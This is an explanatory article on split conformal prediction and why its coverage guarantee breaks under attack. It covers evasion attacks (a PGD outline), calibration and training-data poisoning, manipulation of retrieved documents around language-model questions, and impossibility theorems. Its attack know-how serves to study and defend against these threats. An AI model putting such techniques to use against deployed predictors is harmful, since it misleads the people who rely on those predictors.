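# Why the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction does not hold against adversaries

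## Split conformal prediction and what an attacker can change

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a margin of error around a model's predictions. Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of candidate answers, and a theorem guarantees that the set contains the true one with a probability the user chooses beforehand, such as 90%. According to *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022), Vladimir Vovk and several collaborators pioneered the method in the early 2000s. Interest has grown with machine learning because the theorem holds for any model, including inaccurate ones and neural networks too large to analyse.

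Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, list medical diagnosis and autonomous driving among the applications of conformal prediction. In such settings, someone may have a reason to make the system fail. The coverage theorem assumes that the new case comes from the same random process as the past cases used to calibrate the method. An attacker who edits the new case or the past ones can break this assumption, and the damage they can do depends on which part of the procedure they can change.

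### From a trained model to a prediction set

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version of conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The method splits the labelled data into two parts. One part trains the model, and the other, the calibration set, is kept out of training and used afterwards to measure how wrong the model tends to be. The calibration set need not be large. For example, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses about 500 examples.

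The measuring instrument is a nonconformity score, a number s(x, y) that expresses how badly a candidate label y fits an input x according to the model. A higher score means a worse fit. Most classifiers already output an estimated probability for each label, and the simplest score is one minus that probability:

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

A label to which the model gives probability 0.95 scores 0.05, and a label to which it gives 0.02 scores 0.98. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, the usual score is the distance between the prediction and the candidate value. Some authors, including Scholten and Günnemann, use the same logic but reverse the sign, so that the score measures agreement and labels above a threshold enter the set.

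With a score in hand, and an error rate α that the user tolerates, the procedure takes four steps.

1. Train the model on the training part of the data.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new input, score every candidate label and return all labels whose score does not exceed the threshold. These labels are the prediction set.

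The "+1" in step 3 accounts for the new example alongside the n old ones. It hardly matters for large n, but with n = 8 and α = 0.1 the rank is 9, and there are only eight scores. The convention is then to set the threshold to infinity, so that every label is included in the prediction set, because eight examples are too few to support a 90% guarantee in any other way.

Take a classifier that reads photographs of road signs, with n = 999 calibration photographs and α = 0.1. The rank is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest of the 999 scores, and 99 scores lie above it (leaving ties aside). Suppose that the 900th score is 0.80. A label then enters the set exactly when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.20. Now a new photograph arrives. It shows a stop sign with a branch across part of it, and the model chooses among four labels, with these invented probabilities:

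| Candidate label | Probability | Score | In the prediction set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yield | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| stop (the true label) | 0.30 | 0.70 | yes |
| no entry | 0.10 | 0.90 | no |
| speed limit | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |

The prediction set is {yield, stop}. The model's best guess is wrong, but the set contains the true label, "stop", whose score is 0.10 from the threshold.

Angelopoulos and Bates note that the probability score gives the smallest sets on average but covers hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. The common alternative is the cumulative-probability score of adaptive prediction sets, or APS. A label's score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all labels ranked above it. In the example, "yield" scores 0.55, "stop" 0.85, "no entry" 0.95 and "speed limit" 1.00. The calibration scores must come from the same formula, so the threshold changes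 too. Steps 3 and 4 stay the same, apart from small adjustments that some versions make to avoid empty sets or break ties.

### The guarantee and its one assumption

Write X for the new input, Y for its true label and C(X) for the prediction set. The theorem, which Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders, is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

If no two scores tie, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With 999 calibration points and α = 0.1, it lies between 90% and 90.1%. The nominal level is 1 − α.

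Statisticians call this property marginal coverage, because the probability is an average over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new example. Coverage can be much lower for some kinds of example. Suppose that 80% of the photographs are taken in daylight and 20% at night, and that the sets contain the true label for every daylight photograph and for half of the night ones. Average coverage is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the 90% guarantee holds even though coverage at night is only 50%.

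The theorem assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the n calibration examples and the new one leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite pool, a case that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates also list. Suppose we shuffle 1,000 labelled photographs, use the first 999 for calibration and keep the last one for the test. The draws are not independent, since no photograph can be drawn twice, but each photograph is equally likely to end up last. The proof of coverage needs only this symmetry.

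Data that drift over time are not exchangeable. Barber and colleagues ran conformal prediction on records of electricity usage in Australia, where later observations follow a different distribution from earlier ones. Coverage fell far below the 90% target over a substantial stretch of time, although nobody had tampered with the data.

Besides coverage, users want small sets, because the number of labels in a set reflects how uncertain the prediction is. A user can act on a single label, but a set of all four possible labels gives no information. A procedure that always returned every label would still meet the guarantee, with 100% coverage. The upper bound of 90.1% rules out that procedure, but not every useless one. For example, a procedure that returned all four labels nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage.

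Conformal prediction can itself produce sets that contain most of the labels. If the scores are random noise, unrelated to the input, the theorem still applies, and the sets become random samples of the labels, large enough to reach the nominal coverage. With four labels and 90% coverage, they contain about 3.6 labels on average. The guarantee holds for any model and any score, but the usefulness of the sets depends almost entirely on the quality of both. Scholten and Günnemann therefore require a defence's sets to cover clean data at the nominal level and to stay about as small as ordinary ones. Otherwise, a defence that always returned every label would count as perfect.

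### The threat model

Everything so far concerns clean data, meaning data that no attacker has altered. The effect of an attack depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who can replace the photograph of the stop sign with a blank image will defeat any classifier. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, what it can change and by how much, and what it knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning along these lines and also by whether they take place during training or after deployment.

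An attacker usually wants an ordinary classifier to give a wrong top answer. Against a conformal predictor, the attacker has to push the true label out of the prediction set, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) point out in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*. In the road-sign example, the top answer is already wrong, but the system has not failed because the set still contains "stop". To make it fail, an attacker must lower the probability of "stop" from 0.30 to below 0.20.

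An attacker may instead want to fill the prediction sets with wrong labels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, describe a doctor who uses conformal prediction to tell which of a model's outputs are reliable enough and which need a closer look. If somebody inflates the sets, every case seems to need a closer look, and the tool no longer helps. Such an attack can leave marginal coverage unchanged, in which case a hospital that monitored only coverage would not notice. Scholten and Günnemann define protection against the two goals separately. They call a prediction set coverage reliable if the adversary cannot remove a class from it, and size reliable if the adversary cannot add one. These definitions apply to each individual set, which is stricter than requiring protection on average. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal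 Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also treats an attack's effects on coverage and set size separately.

The most studied attack alters the test input after calibration has finished. The field calls this evasion. The threat model specifies a perturbation set B(x), which contains every altered version of x that the attacker may submit, and for images it is often a ball of radius r:

B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ r}

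The double bars denote Euclidean distance. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If these run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 permits a change of about 0.009 to every value, or of 0.5 to a single one. It is hard to write down the requirement that the alteration must not change the true label, so that a person still sees a stop sign, for example, and the small radius stands in for it. For binary data, Zargarbashi and colleagues count flipped bits, with separate limits for additions and deletions. An attacker can also alter the physical object, as in an attack described by NIST that puts black and white stickers on a road sign.

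An attacker can also choose which unmodified input to submit. No perturbation set restricts this attacker, because the inputs don't change. The attacker needs only a supply of genuine inputs and, ideally, a way to test them first, a capability that NIST lists as query access.

Systems built on language models can also be attacked through the text they retrieve. Many of them add documents or web pages to the user's question before the model answers. NIST warns that an attacker who can modify these sources can influence the model without being its user. If a conformal predictor turns the model's answer probabilities into sets, the attacker can then change the scores without changing the question.

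Calibration poisoning happens before the threshold is computed, so it affects all later prediction sets. In the example, the threshold is the 900th smallest of 999 scores. An attacker who turns some of the highest scores into low ones lowers the threshold, and later sets lose labels. Turning low scores into high ones adds labels instead. The threat model limits how many calibration examples the attacker can change. Zargarbashi and colleagues let the attacker alter the features of at most k calibration examples, each within its own ball, or flip at most k labels. Scholten and Günnemann also let the attacker insert and delete examples. Each insertion, deletion or label flip uses one unit of the attacker's budget. A feature change uses two, because it counts as a deletion followed by an insertion, but it can be arbitrarily large.

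The marginal coverage guarantee holds for any model, however bad, so an attacker who corrupts only the training data cannot break it as long as the calibration and test examples remain exchangeable. The attacker can still make the model worse, and the prediction sets with it. Li and colleagues base their attack on this. Their attacker adds a limited number of doctored examples to the training data, cannot alter the test data, and tries to shrink or widen the sets for chosen inputs. Corrupted training data may also make coverage uneven between groups while the average stays at the nominal level.

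All these attacks are stronger when the attacker knows more about the system. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries, with a range of gray-box cases in between. An attacker on a conformal predictor may know the score function, the threshold and perhaps the calibration examples, as well as the model's parameters. An adaptive attacker knows the conformal procedure and designs the attack around it. Even an attacker who can only send queries and see the prediction sets learns which labels passed the threshold. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, as NIST acknowledges, but they show how a system performs in the worst case. A guarantee that depends on keeping these details secret no longer holds once an attacker learns them.

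| Attack point | What the attacker does | What moves in the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Test input | alters the new input within B(x) | the scores of that input's labels |
| Choice of input | picks among genuine inputs | which inputs the predictor receives |
| Surrounding context | edits documents that the system adds to the input | the scores of that input's labels |
| Calibration data | alters, adds or removes examples, or flips labels | the threshold, and so every later set |
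| Training data | slips in doctored examples | the model, and so every score |

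## How the coverage proof uses exchangeability, and what it leaves unprotected

The proof of the coverage theorem uses exchangeability at one step. An attacker who alters the test input invalidates that step, so the proof no longer bounds coverage. Even without an attacker, the theorem's 90% coverage is only an average over inputs, and a predictor can fail on inputs very close to ones on which it succeeds.

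### The rank argument

The road-sign classifier from earlier uses 999 calibration photographs and α = 0.1. S₁ to S₉₉₉ are the calibration scores, and S₁₀₀₀ is the score of the new photograph's true label. S₁₀₀₀ is unknown when the system runs because the true label is unknown, but the proof requires only that it exists.

1. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when S₁₀₀₀ is at or below the threshold.
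2. One fixed function computes all 1,000 scores. If the 1,000 examples are exchangeable, their scores are exchangeable too.
3. Sort all 1,000 scores from lowest to highest, and suppose that none tie. Exactly one example holds rank 1, exactly one holds rank 2, and so on. By exchangeability, each of the 1,000 examples is equally likely to hold any given rank. The rank of S₁₀₀₀ is therefore uniform on the numbers 1 to 1,000.
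4. The threshold is the 900th smallest of the 999 calibration scores. S₁₀₀₀ lies at or below it exactly when at most 899 calibration scores are smaller, which means that its rank among all 1,000 is at most 900.
5. A uniform rank between 1 and 1,000 is at most 900 with probability 900/1,000, or 90%.

For general n, write k for the threshold's rank, ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The same steps give

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α

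The inequality comes from rounding up. If scores can tie, the equality becomes "at least", as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* notes, so ties never reduce coverage.

In a smaller case, with n = 4 and α = 0.2, the threshold has rank 4, so it is the highest of the four calibration scores. The set misses the true label only if the new score is the highest of all five. Five distinct scores can arrive in 120 orders, and the new score is the highest in 24 of them, or 20%.

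Step 2 is also the reason to keep the calibration examples out of training. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones. If it were trained on the calibration examples, their scores would tend to be too low, and the new score would rank too high too often.

*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) presents the argument as a hypothesis test. For each candidate label, the procedure tests whether the new example with that label could have come from the same source as the earlier ones. The p-value is the share of the 1,000 scores that are at least as high as the candidate's. The prediction set keeps the labels whose p-value exceeds 0.1. For the true label the hypothesis is correct, so the test rejects it at most 10% of the time. To push the true label out of the set, an attacker has to make the example with that label look like an outlier.

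### The step that an attack breaks

Describe the attacker by a function A, which takes an input x and returns some altered version A(x) from the perturbation set B(x). The system now receives A(X), and the score of the true label is no longer s(X, Y) but

T = s(A(X), Y)

Step 1 still holds with T in place of S₁₀₀₀, because the set contains the true label exactly when T does not exceed the threshold. The counting in step 4 also holds. Step 2 fails because the calibration scores come from clean inputs and T comes from an altered one, so swapping the new example with a calibration example changes the joint distribution. Step 3 relies on exchangeability to make the rank of T uniform, so it fails too. If A always finds an alteration that lifts the true label's score above the threshold, the rank is always above 900 and coverage is zero. If A succeeds on half of the inputs that the predictor covered,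 coverage is 45%. Nothing else in the proof limits the loss of coverage, so the proof shows only that coverage lies between 0 and 1.

In the shuffle of 1,000 photographs, the predictor fails on clean data if one of the 100 highest scores ends up in the last place, which happens 10% of the time. The proof relies only on the randomness of the shuffle. After the shuffle, the attacker looks at the score in the last place and raises it, so the proof no longer limits the failure rate to 10%.

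If someone applied the same function A, fixed beforehand, to both the 999 calibration photographs and the new one, all 1,000 scores would be exchangeable again, and the theorem would hold for attacked data. A defender who knew the attack in advance could calibrate this way, but the attacker chooses A and can do so after calibration.

Other attacks break the same symmetry without changing the new input, for example by poisoning the calibration data or adding text around a question. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models on questions alone, and coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the same questions came with invented peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Barber and colleagues, whose electricity data also violated exchangeability, give a bound on the lost coverage that depends on how much the distribution of the data changes when the new example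 is swapped with an old one. The bound is uninformative when that change is close to its maximum, as it can be under an effective attack.

### Coverage given the calibration set

Even with no attacker, the 90% coverage is only an average over calibration sets and new examples. A deployed conformal predictor uses only one calibration set, and an attacker submits particular inputs, so the useful figures are the coverage for a fixed calibration set and the coverage for a fixed input. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) studies both, and they behave very differently.

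Hold the calibration set fixed, and the threshold becomes a plain number q. Let F(q) be the probability that a new clean example's true label scores at most q. Then F(q) is the coverage of this particular predictor. It differs from one calibration set to the next, and its distribution is known exactly if the examples are independent draws from one distribution (exchangeability is not enough here) and the scores are continuous. In that case each F(Sᵢ) is uniform between 0 and 1, because any continuous random variable becomes uniform when its own distribution function is applied to it. The coverage is then the 900th smallest of 999 uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

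coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k) = Beta(900, 100)

Across calibration sets, coverage has a mean of 0.9, in agreement with the theorem, and a standard deviation of about 0.0095. It lies between 88.1% and 91.8% for 95% of calibration sets, and is slightly below 90% for nearly half of them. The standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the calibration set.

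| Calibration examples | Threshold rank | Coverage for the middle 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 90 | about 83% to 95% |
| 999 | 900 | 88.1% to 91.8% |
| 9,999 | 9,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

Vovk derived guarantees from this for users who want a promise about their own calibration set. A simple version of his result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage is at least

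1 − α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For n = 999, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 86.1%. Vovk also gives an exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which improves the figure to about 88.4%. A user who needs 90% with high confidence can use a slightly smaller α.

Vovk also tested the method on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 messages labelled as legitimate email or spam. He calibrated on 999 messages, tested on 1,000 and set α to 0.05. Over eight random splits, the error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% and averaged 5.75%. Some of that variation comes from the limited number of test messages, and he does not regard it as a gross violation of the theory.

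The randomness of the calibration set is therefore a small problem, and a larger set removes it. This holds only for clean data, since F describes clean examples, but it means an attacker gains little from an unlucky threshold.

### Coverage given the input

Now hold the input fixed instead. Coverage given the input x is

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x)

where the probability runs over the calibration set and the label of x. As the night photographs showed, it can be far below the average. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, take this to the extreme with a doctor who tells each patient what range of effects to expect from a blood-pressure drug. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor's ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, if such patients made up no more than 5% of those who came to the clinic.

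Coverage can be uneven even when the model is perfect. Lei and Wasserman take two independent standard normal variables, X and Y, whose distribution is known exactly. The smallest region that contains the pair 90% of the time is a disc around the origin with a radius of about 2.15. Suppose we predict Y from X by taking the vertical slice of the disc at the observed X. At X = 0, the slice covers Y about 97% of the time. At X = 2, it covers Y only 56% of the time, and beyond 2.15 the slice is empty and coverage is zero. The average is exactly 90%. Since X contains no information about Y, it would be better to use the same 90% interval for Y at every X, but both methods have the same marginal coverage.

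Vovk's spam filter shows the same effect on real data. The average error rate was 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. It was 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% for messages with many. Spammers, who have a motive to defeat the filter, thus faced almost twice the nominal 5% error rate without altering anything. Vovk reduced the gap between the two labels by calibrating each on its own examples, which brought their error rates to 5.10% and 5.15%.

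If coverage were at least 90% for every input, an attacker who chose or altered inputs before seeing the calibration set could not push coverage below 90%, provided that the alterations did not change how likely each label was. An attacker who knew the threshold could still look for inputs on which this particular predictor failed. This guarantee would be a much stronger defence than marginal coverage, though still incomplete, but no useful method can provide it.

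### The impossibility theorems

The requirement is that, for every distribution of the data, coverage given the input be at least 1 − α for all inputs x except a set with probability zero under that distribution. Lei and Wasserman proved in *Distribution-free prediction bands for non-parametric regression* (2014) that no useful predictor can meet this requirement. Vovk adapted their proof and extended the result to classification.

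Vovk's theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution and inputs in a separable metric space, a technical condition that holds for any finite list of numbers, including an image. It applies to inputs that are not atoms. An atom is a single input value with a positive probability of its own, such as one particular answer to a multiple-choice question. If a predictor satisfies the requirement, then under every distribution, and at almost every input that is not an atom:

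- in classification, each possible label enters the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α, whether it is plausible or not;
- in regression, where the label is a number, the prediction set has infinite total length with probability at least 1 − α.

With four road-sign labels and α = 0.1, the sets contain at least 3.6 labels on average, and a score of pure noise also produces sets of that average size. With 1,000 labels, they contain at least 900 on average.

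The proof for classification compares two data distributions. Suppose that under the first, a predictor includes the label "yield" less than 90% of the time on some group E of inputs that are not atoms. Since no single input in E has positive probability, we can shrink E until the training and calibration data almost never contain an example from it. The second distribution is the same as the first, except that the true label of every input in E is "yield". The data look almost the same under both distributions, so the predictor still includes "yield" too rarely in E. Coverage in E is then below 90%, which contradicts the requirement. The predictor must therefore have included "yield" at least 90% of the time under the first distribution. The same reasoning applies to every other label.

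The conclusion cannot be any stronger because, as Vovk points out, the useless procedure that returns every label nine times out of ten, and otherwise none, satisfies the requirement. Lei and Wasserman give a slightly different version for numerical labels, in which the largest length of the prediction set over an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of any input that is not an atom is infinite with probability 1. Vovk's probability of 1 − α is safer, because a predictor could make a single random choice for all inputs at once, returning everything 90% of the time and nothing otherwise, and its sets would then be finite 10% of the time.

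The theorem has an exception for inputs with positive probability, where one can calibrate using only examples with exactly the same input. This helps only when inputs recur, as with a short questionnaire. Digital photographs could qualify, since there are finitely many of them and each could have a tiny positive probability. But 90% coverage would take at least nine calibration copies of the same photograph, pixel for pixel, and no realistic collection would contain them.

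Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be possible. In the clinic, inaccurate ranges might be acceptable for a few rare types of patient, as long as no large group received them. They required coverage of at least 1 − α within every group of inputs that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. An easy way to achieve this is to require marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, that means 99.5% coverage instead of 95%. The predictor then misses 0.5% of all cases, and even if every miss falls in one group with a tenth of the population, the error rate there is 5%.

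The price is much larger sets. Barber and colleagues proved that, for numerical labels, there is essentially nothing better. If the distribution of inputs has no atoms, the expected length of the sets is at least

min over c between 0 and 1 of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] · L(1 − cαδ)

Here L(p) is the shortest average length that sets with marginal coverage p can have when the distribution is known. At c = 1 the formula gives the length that the easy solution needs. Smaller values of c describe a variant that sometimes returns an empty set. Protecting every small group therefore requires sets about as long as those needed for nearly perfect coverage of everybody. For α = 0.1 and groups that make up one in a thousand examples, the easy solution needs marginal coverage of 99.99%. Split conformal prediction then has a finite threshold only with at least 9,999 calibration examples.

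Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, guarantee a weaker form of coverage, within each group on a list fixed in advance, by calibrating each group separately. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) instead requires the coverage errors, weighted by a function of the input, to average to zero. If the function equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, this requirement gives coverage for that group. Requiring it for every function would amount to coverage given the input, so a usable method has to limit which functions it uses.

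Whether a collection has too many groups depends on their shape. Barber and colleagues measure the size of a collection by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can separate in every possible way. For balls in d dimensions, it is d + 1. They show that once the VC dimension reaches 2n + 2, a guarantee for all groups in the collection is again no better than the easy solution. The result assumes a continuous distribution of inputs and a guarantee that extends to all exchangeable data. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so the VC dimension of balls is 3,073, while 2n + 2 is only 2,000 for n = 999. If we treat pixel values as continuous, 999 calibration images are too few to guarantee coverage in every ball that contains a fraction δ of the images and still do better than the easy solution. The balls used as perturbation sets typically contain a far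 smaller fraction.

All these theorems concern guarantees that hold for every distribution, so a deployed predictor may still cover every input well. If the distribution is smooth, Lei and Wasserman's own method approaches the desired coverage at each input as the data grow, and Vovk cites useful sets with exact coverage under a Gaussian linear model. The theorems imply only that a method without such assumptions cannot guarantee good coverage at every input. They do not establish how low coverage can fall at an input an attacker targets.

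### The strip example

In a one-dimensional example, the input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the true label is the same everywhere, so changing the input never changes the correct answer. The model's nonconformity score for the true label follows a sawtooth pattern over 100 cells of width 0.01, rising steadily from 0 to 1 across each cell from left to right and dropping back to 0 where the next cell starts.

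For a random input, this score is uniform between 0 and 1, so with many calibration examples the threshold is very close to 0.9. The prediction set contains the true label in the first nine tenths of every cell and omits it in the last tenth, a strip of width 0.001. The 100 strips have a total width of 0.1, so coverage is 90%, as guaranteed.

An attacker who can move the input by up to 0.009 can shift any covered point to the right into the missed strip of the same cell, which reduces coverage from 90% to 0. The attacker does not need to know where the strips are, since moving in the direction that raises the score is enough.

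Suppose the model's score for the true label instead rises steadily from 0 at the left end of the whole interval to 1 at the right end. The scores are still uniform between 0 and 1, so the threshold is again 0.9 and coverage is 90%. The missed inputs form one block between 0.9 and 1. An attacker who can move an input by 0.009 succeeds only if the input starts in that block or within 0.009 of it, so coverage falls to 89.1%.

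| Largest move allowed | Coverage, single ramp | Coverage, 100 teeth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 89.9% | 70% |
| 0.002 | 89.8% | 50% |
| 0.003 | 89.7% | 30% |
| 0.0045 | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.009 | 89.1% | 0% |

The saw-toothed model's coverage falls this quickly because most points have a strip on both sides, and the attacker can move each point to the nearer one. Half of the full distance is therefore enough for every point except a few in the first cell.

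The calibration scores of the two models have the same distribution. Split conformal prediction sets its threshold from these scores alone, so the threshold also has the same distribution for both models, although under attack one loses less than one percentage point of coverage and the other loses all of it. A model with teeth on part of the interval and a ramp on the rest can lose any amount in between. Marginal coverage of 90% is therefore compatible with any worst-case coverage under attack, from almost 90% to zero.

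Coverage guarantees for groups do not help here either. Each of the 100 cells has 90% coverage, so the saw-toothed model would pass a coverage test in every cell, yet an attacker can reach uncovered inputs without leaving a cell. Groups as narrow as the strips would expose the problem, but 1,000 groups would need separate calibration, and the same groups would not expose it in a model with finer teeth.

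More calibration data do not protect against the attack. With 999 examples, the threshold usually lies between 0.881 and 0.918, so the strips begin a little earlier or later in each cell, but an attacker who can move the input by 0.0092 still reaches them. With a million examples, the threshold lies within about 0.0006 of 0.9, which fixes the edges of the strips more precisely but leaves the strips in place. Coverage under attack remains zero, even though coverage on clean data gets closer to 90%.

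We cannot determine from scores at clean inputs alone how much the score can change within a short distance of an input. Finding out whether trained networks behave more like the ramp or the saw requires running actual attacks.

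## Perturbing the test input

An attacker who alters the input after calibration changes the true label's score but not the threshold. Coverage is the share of true-label scores at or below the threshold, so the loss of coverage depends on how many scores the attacker can push above it.

### Reading coverage from the attacked scores

As before, q is the threshold for a fixed calibration set and T is the true label's score after the attack. Let F_att(t) be the probability that T is at most t. Then

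coverage under attack = P(T ≤ q) = F_att(q)

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) uses this formula to analyse systems that detect hostile network traffic. On clean data, the clean distribution function F replaces F_att, and F(q) is about 90%.

Suppose that the clean true-label scores follow a standard normal distribution. Scores of the form 1 − p(y | x) are not normally distributed, but an increasing function can transform any continuous score into a normal one without changing the prediction sets, because the sets depend only on the order of the scores. With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, q is 1.28. If the attack raises every true-label score by 0.5, the label stays in the set only if its clean score was at most 0.78, which is true of 78% of standard normal draws.

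| Rise in every true-label score | Nominal level 90% (q = 1.28) | Nominal level 95% (q = 1.64) | Nominal level 99% (q = 2.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 87% | 97% |
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 24% | 36% | 63% |

A higher nominal level absorbs small shifts, at the price of larger sets on clean data, but not large ones.

Real attacks raise some scores more than others. Let S be the clean score of the true label and G the largest rise that the attacker can produce for that particular input. Li proves that the best possible attack reduces coverage by exactly

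P(q − G < S ≤ q)

An attack reduces coverage only by pushing scores from below the threshold to above it, so the average increase in score does not determine how much coverage is lost. Suppose the scores are standard normal and coverage is 90% before the attack. Raising every score by 1 reduces coverage to 61%. Raising a random half of the scores by 2 and leaving the rest unchanged gives the same average increase but reduces coverage to 57%.

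For very small attacks, the loss of coverage is roughly the rise in the score multiplied by the density of clean scores at the threshold. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* gives a bound on the coverage error that, to first order, grows with the size of the perturbation, the length of the model's gradient and that density. In the normal example, the density at 1.28 is 0.176, so a rise of 0.1 should reduce coverage by about 1.8 percentage points, and the exact figure is 1.9. For a rise of 2, the approximation gives 35 points but the true loss is 66, because the scores become denser towards the middle of the distribution.

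### How an attack raises the score

Finding the worst input in a perturbation set is NP-hard in general (Carlevaro, Oneto et al., 2025, *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*), so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Attackers therefore approximate it. Neural networks are differentiable because their training requires it, so an attacker who knows the network can compute the gradient of p(y | x) with respect to the input. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which a slight change would move the true label's probability.

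1. Start from the clean input x and its true label y.
2. Compute the gradient of the true label's probability at the current input.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that lowers this probability.
4. If the result lies outside B(x), replace it with the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 100 times.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) perturbs the input in several small steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step, which needs less computation but usually gives a weaker attack. Neither method uses the conformal procedure. Both try to make the classifier wrong by lowering p(y | x), the probability of the true label y. This raises the score 1 − p(y | x) by the same amount, which can push y out of the prediction set and reduce coverage.

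Small changes can have large effects because an image has so many values. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values of a small colour image, and every weight is 0.02 or −0.02. The attacker may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every change follows the sign of its weight, the score rises by about 1.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.035, 55 times less. With standard normal scores, the attack would cut coverage from 90% to about 26%, while the random changes would hardly affect it. Close to any given input, a real network behaves much like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights.

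### Coverage losses on photographs

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, ran the experiment that later work starts from. They trained image classifiers in the ordinary way, split the held-out images into two equal halves, calibrated on one half without altering it, and attacked every image in the other half with PGD. The attacker could move each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32 images with 10 and 100 classes, and 0.25 on the larger photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Spread evenly over a CIFAR image, a distance of 0.125 is about 0.6 of one brightness step per value, on the usual scale of 256 steps. Gendler and colleagues repeated the split 50 times with a 90% nominal level and the score 1 − p(y | x). For ResNet classifiers, a common type of image network, they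 found:

| Data | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 12.2% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 19.6% | 38.0% |

Coverage was 90% on clean test images. The CIFAR-10 attack lowered coverage as much as raising every score by about 1.9 would in the normal example. With VGG-19, an older network design, coverage on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30%.

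These figures are upper limits on worst-case coverage, since PGD can miss a perturbation that would make the prediction set exclude the true label. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) derives certified limits on how far an ordinary predictor's coverage can fall, and these hold for all perturbation sizes simultaneously. Gendler and colleagues also propose a method that uses a higher threshold to maintain coverage under worst-case perturbations.

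### Missing labels and useless sets

Under attack, VGG-19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 55%, well above its coverage of about 30%. So for at least a quarter of the images, the true label had the highest probability but was not in the prediction set. Those sets must have been empty, because the score 1 − p(y | x) is lowest for the most probable label, and if that label is excluded, so is every other. The network classifies 93% of clean images correctly, so a threshold set for 90% coverage can exclude even a correct top label if its probability is low, and the attack lowered the probability of many more correct labels.

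Unlike an empty set, a small set without the true label does not show the user that something is wrong. In the road-sign example, a label needed a probability of at least 0.20 to be included, and the set was {yield, stop}. Suppose an attack changes the probabilities to 0.75 for "yield", 0.10 for "stop", 0.10 for "no entry" and 0.05 for "speed limit". The set becomes {yield}, which omits the true label, "stop", but looks more certain to a user.

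Coverage can also fall without an attacker. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) applied a threshold calibrated on clean images to ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with blur, altered contrast and other corruptions. Coverage was 84% under a moderate change in brightness and 5% under a severe change in contrast. Under the contrast change, 76% of images received an empty set and another 19% received a set with only wrong labels. The average set size was 0.32, so anyone who judged the predictor by set size would have thought it very precise.

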